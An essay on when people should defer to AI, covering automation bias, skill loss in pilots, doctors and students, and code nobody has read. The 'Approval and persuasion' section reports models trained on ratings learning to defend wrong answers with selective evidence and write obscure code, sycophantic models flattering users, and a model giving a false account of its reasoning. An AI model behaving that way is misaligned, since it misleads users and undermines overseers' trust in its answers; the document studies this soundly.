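The calculation treats a person and a machine as two sources with different error rates. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that it also matters whether any human understands the answer. When a patient relies on a specialist, someone in the community understands the matter, and other people can question the specialist, contest the answer and hold the specialist responsible. If no human understands a machine's answer, the whole community lacks the understanding that a specialist would have had.

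People can question a chatbot too, perhaps more patiently than they could question most professors, but a model's account of its own reasoning can be false, as when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. Human experts also give false accounts of how they reached a conclusion, but their colleagues can work through the subject themselves and judge whether the conclusion is sound.

This difference may not matter much to a single patient, who can't follow either the specialist or the machine and would reasonably choose whichever has the better record. The argument is stronger against everyone deferring at once, because then nobody would be left to notice that the machine had started to fail. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people should use a treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for over a century and still do with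 lithium. They want scientists to label such findings as verified but not yet understood, and to explain first those that many other findings rely on or whose failure would do serious harm.

Someone might object that if AI systems can explain and criticise scientific claims, they could count as members of the community, and then the community would understand those claims. Heidari and Mohseni answer that a machine's understanding still wouldn't be human understanding, which they think is the purpose of science. They argue that people need to understand for themselves so they can contest what others do in their name. This answer will not persuade anyone who thinks the purpose of science is simply to find the truth.

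They also point out that current AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that people can't sanction them as they would a colleague. They accept that this could change, since communities decide who belongs to them and have changed their minds before. They still argue that, regardless of who belongs, people need some humans who understand the subject well enough to check, as long as no one can confirm a machine's reliability and aims without relying on machines.

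Philosophers also disagree about whether to call such a machine an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, say an AI system can't be one because expertise requires understanding. They allow that a person and a machine working well together might qualify. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts against objections from Boisseau. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority, which doesn't require it to be an expert. The label probably matters less in deciding whether to defer than the machine's record and whether anyone can catch its mistakes.

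### How people defer in practice

People don't follow the calculation when deciding whether to defer. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

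People sometimes defer too little to a machine that outperforms them. In an experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, only slightly above the 74 percent of those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, though the researchers had written its instructions carefully.

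In other experiments people defer too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestions were right, and 20 percent when the suggestions were wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw only correct advice from a language model scored 85 percent, and those who saw errors in half the cases scored 73 percent.

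Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found the same thing outside medicine. They gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and let them consult a chatbot. In one experiment, a chatbot that gave right answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and one that gave wrong answers lowered it by 15. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

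These experiments planted far more errors than a machine that is right 99 percent of the time would make. Someone who always followed such a machine would look foolish in the laboratory and do very well in practice. The results are more worrying for reviewers, whose whole job is to catch the rare mistake. Rarity itself makes that harder. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, as airport screeners do. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In the earlier calculation, the person would probably catch fewer than eight of the machine's ten errors, even before its answers influenced them. (Reviewers may also lose their skill over time.)

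### Approval and persuasion

A machine can also learn to make its errors harder to see. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for seeming right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect in 2024 on programming tasks and questions about long texts, giving people only a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percent on the questions and 18 percent on the programs. The model had learned, for example, to defend wrong answers with selective evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

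The same problem later appeared outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users so much. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they trusted that model more.

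Anthropic looked for such effects in about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. The study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), used an AI model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. Claude could distort a user's beliefs by confirming, with no basis, that someone has romantic feelings for them. It could distort their value judgments by telling them what to value in a partner, and their actions by writing a whole message to a partner that they then send word for word.

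The study found potential for severe distortion of reality in only about one conversation in 1,300, of value judgments in one in 2,100, and of actions in one in 6,000. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 77,000 such conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. The study measured potential harm because Anthropic generally couldn't see what users did afterwards.

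Users gave these conversations better ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's judgment or script, which suggests regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether deference is going well, especially for people who have been misled and don't know it.

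AI systems can also change people's minds when used to persuade. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and others reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

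This undermines Goldman's first test. He thought the expert who answers every objection probably knows more. If a machine can out-argue the best human debaters whether it is right or wrong, winning the argument is weak evidence that it knows more, at least when no equally capable machine argues the other side. A persuasive machine may still be right, but someone who wants to use their own judgment as a check should write down their answer before reading the machine's case.

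### The feeling of understanding

It is harder for people to be careful with a machine's reasoning when they wrongly believe they follow it than when they know they don't. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could give scientists illusions of understanding. A scientist might think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a tool predicts or explains it well. They might think they are considering every possible explanation when they are considering only those the tool can test. Or they might think the tool has no standpoint, when it reflects its data and its makers.

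Psychologists have measured how easily people mistake other people's understanding for their own. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented discoveries, such as rocks that glow. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they weren't given the explanation. The effect disappeared when they read that the scientists were keeping their work secret. People seem to feel they understand something when they believe they could get the explanation. A chatbot that can explain anything on request could therefore make people feel they understand nearly every subject.

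Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) also found that people trusted a language model's answers more when the explanations were longer, even if the extra length made the answers no more accurate. Using AI can also distort people's view of their own performance. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance exam with ChatGPT's help. They got about three more right than a comparison group but overestimated their scores by about four.

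A sensible explanation isn't good evidence that the model has found the real cause. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave language models two tasks, adjusting how software turns programs into machine code and choosing settings for training other AI models. In the task where a model could observe little of what determined the result, its changes worked more often than its explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the task where it could observe more, its explanations were right more often than its changes worked, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have used them to tell which kind of failure to expect. With only two tasks tested, the gap could differ elsewhere.

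People can easily check whether they only think they understand something by trying to explain it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, then asked them to write out how each one works. After trying, most people rated their understanding lower. A doctor could test their understanding of a machine's recommendation in the same way, by closing the chat and explaining to a colleague why the drug should work and which patients it might harm. A doctor who can't do this may still be right to prescribe the drug, but should base the decision on the machine's record with similar patients, however convincing its explanation was.

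## How people lose skills that machines exercise for them

People who trust a machine because of its track record stop practising the task it has taken over, and after a few years they may be worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how this happens to the operators of industrial plants. Engineers who see operators as slow and unreliable automate as much of the work as they can, which is mostly the routine part, and leave operators to take over when something goes wrong. But operators learned to handle those harder cases by doing the routine work.

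An experienced operator who wants to raise the output of a process makes a few small adjustments, and the output rises smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and makes the output swing back and forth. Operators who have only watched the controls for several years may become beginners again. They will have to take over just when something has gone wrong, and may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own overcorrection.

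Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so Bainbridge thought classroom lessons without practical exercises were a poor substitute. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day worked as well as they did because the people watching them had once run plants by hand, which the next generation would never have done.

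Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Managers may ask operators to keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely need to step in.

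*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a similar trade-off for AI. Workers put in less effort when they have more help, and their skill grows more slowly when they put in less effort, but it fades at the same rate as before. Suppose there are two skill levels, and a worker moves up at rate λ and slips back at rate μ. In the long run, the share of time spent at the higher level is

λ / (λ + μ)

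If λ is three times μ, the worker is at the higher level three-quarters of the time. If that level produces 10 units a day and the lower one 6, the average is 9. Now suppose that AI help reduces effort so much that λ falls to the same value as μ. The worker is then at the higher level only half the time, and the average without counting the help is 8. The help has to add more than one unit a day to be worth having, even if the AI never makes a mistake. (These numbers are invented, and for most jobs nobody has measured the real ones.)

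### What airline pilots forget

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

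Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots had done these things earlier in their careers, so the study is only indirect evidence that the pilots had got worse. But it fits the findings of Winfred Arthur and colleagues, who in 1998 combined the results of many studies of people who had gone without practice and found that mental skills faded more than physical ones. Manual flying seems to fade too. In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found that how pilots flew a simulator by hand was related to how much flying they had done recently.

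The copilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, may never have had the skill they needed, though people often cite the crash as a case of lost skill. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, the crew never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

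### Three effects that look alike

Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it, and both differ from making less effort while help is available. A taxi driver who knew a city well may forget its streets after ten years of following a satnav. A new driver who has always used one may never learn them. Another driver may know the streets but pay no attention to them while the satnav is on.

Three drivers may all take a wrong turn when their satnavs fail: one who wasn't paying attention, one who has forgotten the streets, and one who never learned them. The first will soon recover, the second will probably relearn the streets faster than a beginner, and the third will have to start from nothing. Deskilling usually covers both losing an ability and never acquiring it. Reduced effort can lead to either, but it isn't itself the loss of a skill. To tell these effects apart, researchers need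 to test people before they get the machine, test them again after taking it away, and then wait to see whether they recover, but few studies do all three.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still examined many patients without it.

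The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

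The doctors may not have lost any skill, though. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. With the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent. Busier doctors or different patients could explain both lower rates, although the drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

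The doctors were also still working without AI on nearly half their patients, so they can hardly have lacked practice. If the AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely that they had got used to help and looked less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compares how often thirteen Norwegian doctors found polyps before, during and after using an AI system, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they had the AI, 26.7 percent while they had it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between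 the patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their rate before the AI.

Any harm in Poland may have been temporary, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. But the Norwegian results don't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm.

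Other studies of colonoscopy are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady after doctors began using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI, the Polish study.

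### Learning with the answer at hand

There is better evidence that people learn less when a machine does the exercise for them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints and some with only their books and notes. All then took a test without help.

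Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those with only books and notes, but scored 17 percent lower on the test. Pupils with the hint version solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The hints apparently prevented the harm, but solving more than twice as many problems didn't measurably improve the pupils' test scores. The ordinary chatbot got only about half the problems right, whereas the researchers had given the hint version the correct solutions, so wrong answers may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

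Adults who already know a subject well can have the same trouble when they learn something new in it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

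Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant. Four people had it write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Four others kept asking it to find and fix their errors, and averaged 24 percent. Seven asked only about concepts, solved their own errors and averaged 65 percent, in little more time than those who delegated everything. Two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so the more curious programmers may have been better learners anyway. (Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and has no obvious interest in finding that it harms learning.)

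*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials with 1,222 people in total. The most careful one analyzed results from 585 people, who worked through 11 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who'd had the AI solved 71 percent of these, and the others solved 77 percent. In a smaller trial on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent. In all three trials, people who had lost the AI were also more likely to skip questions, though in the largest one the difference could easily be due to chance.

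These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, too soon for anyone to have forgotten how to add fractions. The AI group had missed some practice and may have been less willing to make an effort for a small flat fee once the help was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by André Barcaui that gives better evidence of lasting effects. In a surprise test after 45 days, students who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied in the traditional way.

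Fan also describes a more positive result, from a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who'd had an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it than people who had never had one, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had the assistant.

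Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, tend to find that AI helps. One on mathematics education, cited by Fan, reports an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations but notes that studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. Reviews that separate performance with AI from later performance without it find a clear short-term boost but uncertain effects afterward. The results of the trials look much more consistent when sorted by whether the person or the AI did the thinking. People who had the AI produce answers usually learned less, while those who used it to understand something usually did at least as well as people without it. But in most of the trials people chose how to use the AI, so this pattern may partly reflect how well those people learn anyway.

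### Essays and brain waves

In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT measured brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. The researchers reported that some of the differences persisted, and called the effect "cognitive debt". Newspapers around the world reported that ChatGPT was bad for the brain.

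Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise several objections in a comment on the study by Kosmyna and colleagues. They calculate that a study like this needs about 159 people. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they allowed for results that would appear by chance. They also counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't show how active anyone's brain was overall. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no help, which makes it hard to claim that all outside help creates a debt.

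Unsurprisingly, people can't quote sentences they didn't write. The experiment is reasonable evidence that they put less effort into essays when ChatGPT helps, but it provides very little evidence on whether they become worse writers.

### Ten years of homework

Trials last for minutes or weeks, so they can't show the effects of years of everyday AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which were much harder to give to one.

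After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, college students spent less and less time on word problems compared with graph problems. The gap reached 27 percent after 11 quarters. It was 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, and researchers found no change among ten-year-olds. Students also began to answer word problems faster in unsupervised placement tests but not in supervised ones, so they had probably not just become quicker at mathematics.

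The researchers then looked at questions that supervised placement tests assign at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 70 percent of such questions right, they would now get about 64 percent right. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

This pattern is hard to explain without AI, but nobody observed whether any particular student used it. The test data came from a separate set of records, so the researchers couldn't link a student's shortcuts to that student's later mistakes. The supervised result is also based on only 6,698 answers, and the drop in the odds could be anything from 2 to 44 percent.

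### What about long division?

People have given up many skills without regret. Few adults can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone can navigate by the stars or shoe a horse. If a machine does something better, people can spend the time they once spent practising it on something more useful. Learning less about a software library arguably doesn't matter if nobody will ever need to write code for it again.

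Calculators are a good test of this argument because researchers have studied them for decades. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally became no worse at arithmetic on paper, and average pupils got better. The exception was the fourth grade, where heavy use seemed to hold average pupils back. At that age, nine or ten, most children are still learning written multiplication and division. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) argues similarly, but without data, that calculators harm pupils who use them before understanding place value and basic operations, but not those who use them afterwards.

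Giving up long division also does adults little harm because calculators almost never make mistakes, a broken one is cheap to replace, and plenty of engineers know how they work. Even someone who can't do long division can roughly check a calculator's answer. Dividing 8,051 by 83 should give a little less than 100, so an answer of 970 must come from a typing error.

The argument fails when people need the lost skill to judge the machine. A programmer who can't find errors in code can't tell whether an AI system has written bad code, and finding errors was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial. A doctor can easily dismiss a bubble that the AI has marked on the screen, but only a doctor who still looks carefully will spot a growth that the AI didn't mark. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) describes a similar distinction made by the philosopher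 Daniel Dennett. In his view, a tractor replaces a farmer's labour but not the farmer's comprehension, whereas AI can replace comprehension too.

A doctor who is right 80 percent of the time can still help a hospital find most of the errors of a machine that is right 99 percent of the time, because the hospital can retest the patients on whom the two disagree. If the doctor's accuracy falls to 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 500 of every thousand cases, including only five of the machine's ten errors. The hospital would catch as many by retesting 500 patients at random.

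Even a doctor who keeps every skill may be unable to judge the decisions of a much stronger machine. Bainbridge also noticed that if a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, a person who has to judge the computer's decisions has "an impossible task". But skills would still help people notice gross failures and manage when the machine is down. They also help people understand what a machine has found, as they helped Radziwiłł and Dunn with the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

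### Staying in practice

A machine can give hints and leave the learner to find the answer. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between the two kinds of hint could have been chance. In the largest trial by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly asked for hints solved 76 percent of the final problems, about the same as people who'd had no AI. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent. The Turkish trial is better evidence that hints reduce the harm, because the researchers decided who got them.

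People can also try a task before getting help. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies that compared students who tackled a problem before a lesson with students who had the lesson first. Those who tried the problem first learned about 0.36 standard deviations more, even though they often failed to solve it. These studies didn't involve AI, but an AI system can easily wait for an attempt and then comment on it. In a 2026 trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

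The comments have to be specific, though. In another trial in Fan's review, with 329 students, those who got instructions from an AI on what to change had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect. Beginners often don't know what to do with a question like "How could you make this clearer?"

*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a system that has learners practise in simulated situations. Its learners gained about 0.56 standard deviations more than people who used a plain AI assistant. Their advantage over people who used an AI that taught like a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance.

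Bainbridge suggested that people who already have a skill keep it by running the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that would be absurd, she wanted companies to provide simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought operators should practise general problem-solving strategies as well as fixed responses. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Judging by what the pilots in Casner's study found hard, pilots should probably also turn off the map sometimes.

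Some of the best evidence for regular practice comes from resuscitation, another skill that people rarely need but must then use immediately. In a 2019 trial by Anderson, Cheng and colleagues, hospital staff practised chest compressions and rescue breaths every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58 percent of the monthly group performed excellently, compared with 26 percent of the three-month group and 15 percent of the yearly group. Since mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones, a doctor or engineer might need to practise diagnosis at least as often.

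Regular work without the machine may not preserve people's skills if they do it half-heartedly. The Polish doctors worked without AI on nearly half their patients, and their detection rate still fell. It can also be hard to get people to work without the machine at all. When Shen and Tamkin first tried out their experiment, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did.

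## Institutions and infrastructure that run on machine reasoning

Nobody understands the whole of the modern economy even now, so it may not seem like a new problem if machines make it incomprehensible. Pencils are cheap and plentiful even though, as the free-market writer Leonard Read argued in his essay *I, Pencil* (1958), no single person knows how to make one. The job takes loggers, graphite miners, chemists and the people who build their tools.

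Somebody understands each part of making a pencil. If a batch of pencils snaps too easily, the manufacturer can ask the graphite supplier, who can ask a chemist, and one of them can probably say what went wrong. Understanding is distributed when, for every part of a system, people can find someone who can explain it and say when it would fail. This distributed understanding is missing when questions about some part lead to a machine and no person can answer them.

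Somebody also has to know how the parts of a system fit together. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) describes a team of students who quickly built a software product in an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt, a term Kosmyna and colleagues used for individual essay writers. Storey writes that no programmer has ever had to understand all of a large system, but the team needs to know enough between them to change it safely.

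### Code that nobody has read in full

Software is probably the field where machines have most quickly come to produce more than people can read. Developers download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who wrote the original version and now works at Anthropic, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At least two other copies reviewed each change, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

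Sumner read a lot of the new code but relied mainly on these reviews and on a test suite that makes over a million checks. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one of them, a necessary line of code sat inside a safety check. Zig always runs such a check, but Rust removes it from the finished program, so the line stopped running without any warning. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

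GitHub did something similar with the program that runs its Copilot coding agents. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that Stephen Toub led the project, agents wrote most of the code for about $120,000, and no human read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and arrived in 128 batches for human review. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, an average batch of just over 6,000 lines would take two working days, and the whole program would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

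Both projects started from code that people already knew. Sumner says that anyone who understood the old Bun can understand the new one, because the agents translated it file by file and kept its structure. That is plausible, though he is judging his own project, which used his employer's model. When agents write a program from scratch, there is no older version that people already understand.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides some evidence about whether people can maintain such code. In the study, 35 people each wrote one short piece of code themselves and produced another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. People searched the code they had written themselves 20 percent faster and found 11 percent more of the errors in it. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the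 task understood their code worst.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which developers, working without AI, changed code that other people had written, either with or without an AI assistant. It found no significant difference in the quality of the result and no clear difference in speed. The two findings are consistent if code written with AI is no harder for a newcomer to read, but its own authors understand it less well than they would if they had written it without AI. Both experiments used far fewer than 800,000 lines of code.

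AI agents may have more trouble working with code written by other agents than with code written by people. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had agents write replacements that passed the same tests. They then gave agents a further task on either the original human code or the replacement. The agents mostly did worse on the replacement, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the gap, but small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more of it. The study used models that were about a year old and didn't test human maintainers.

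In real projects, people still do most of the upkeep on agents' code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) puts their share of the changes at about 83 percent, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that people made most of the changes under every way of counting. The latter study followed 854,139 lines in 215 open-source projects and compared agents' code with people's in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervised tended to last longer without changes than human code. For Devin, an agent that works alone, whether its code outlasted human code depended on the statistical method.

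Code may go unchanged for years because it works, because hardly anyone uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to risk changing it, so long survival is not necessarily good news. Storey lists reluctance to change a system among the signs of cognitive debt. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when a bug appears, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then reruns its tests and carries on. This may work for years, but each repair makes the team a little more dependent on the AI.

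### Five months to explain a few minutes

People can also fail to understand a system even when they understand each of its parts. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down for the day, fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. US regulators published their account on 30 September, nearly five months later.

Regulators traced the fall to a program that a large investor used to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading added to the volume, so the selling program sold faster,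 although hardly any new buyers had appeared. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Even that account was incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with helping cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. Economists still disagree about how much each cause mattered.

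The selling program's rule was simple enough to state in one sentence, and somebody presumably understood each of the other programs too, but nobody had understood how they would behave together. Investigators could eventually work it out because they had complete records and could ask people what their programs were for. If the programs had been large neural networks, the records would have been just as good, but some of those questions would have had no answer.

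### Theories that only predict

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) fears that science could end up with theories that predict experiments extremely accurately but that no human can understand. Scientists use a theory they understand to find errors, suggest new hypotheses by analogy and know where it will fail. Without such theories, they might need AI to explain theories as well as produce them, which Jeannot calls an "intellectual dependency from which there is no obvious exit".

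Jeannot presents this as a prospect, and it does not describe most of science today, but weather forecasting is close to it. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather, beat the leading physics-based forecast on most measures. The European weather centre that produces that forecast has run its own AI model alongside it since 2025. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere as well as they ever did, but they don't know how GraphCast gets better answers than their equations do.

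Forecasters also still need physics-based models. GraphCast learned from records of past weather that scientists partly reconstructed by combining measurements with such a model. If forecasters stopped maintaining that model because GraphCast predicts better, they would lose a way to check GraphCast and one of the main tools for producing its successor's training data.

### How the old way disappears

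Imagine a company with 200 engineers who can design a water treatment plant without AI. A machine starts producing designs that are as good and much cheaper. Rival companies use it, so a company that doesn't will lose contracts. It then makes little sense to spend eight years training a young engineer to do by hand what nobody will pay for, and the company stops recruiting. If 5 percent of the remaining experts leave each year, the number left after *t* years is

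*N*(*t*) = 200 × 0.95^*t*

This gives 98 after 14 years and 43 after 30. No one has to decide to abolish the old method, and for most of that time the company could truthfully say it still employs people who know it.

A real staff can shrink to zero, even though the formula never gets there. If the engineers' ages were spread evenly from 25 to 65 and they left only to retire, five would leave each year, and the last would leave after 40 years. Most would be out of practice long before then.

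Rebuilding is slow because experts have to train experts. If the company changes its mind after 30 years and each of the 43 remaining experts can train one newcomer at a time, it will have 86 experts after eight years and 172 after sixteen. Getting back above 200 will take a third round of training, or 24 years in total, even if nobody retires.

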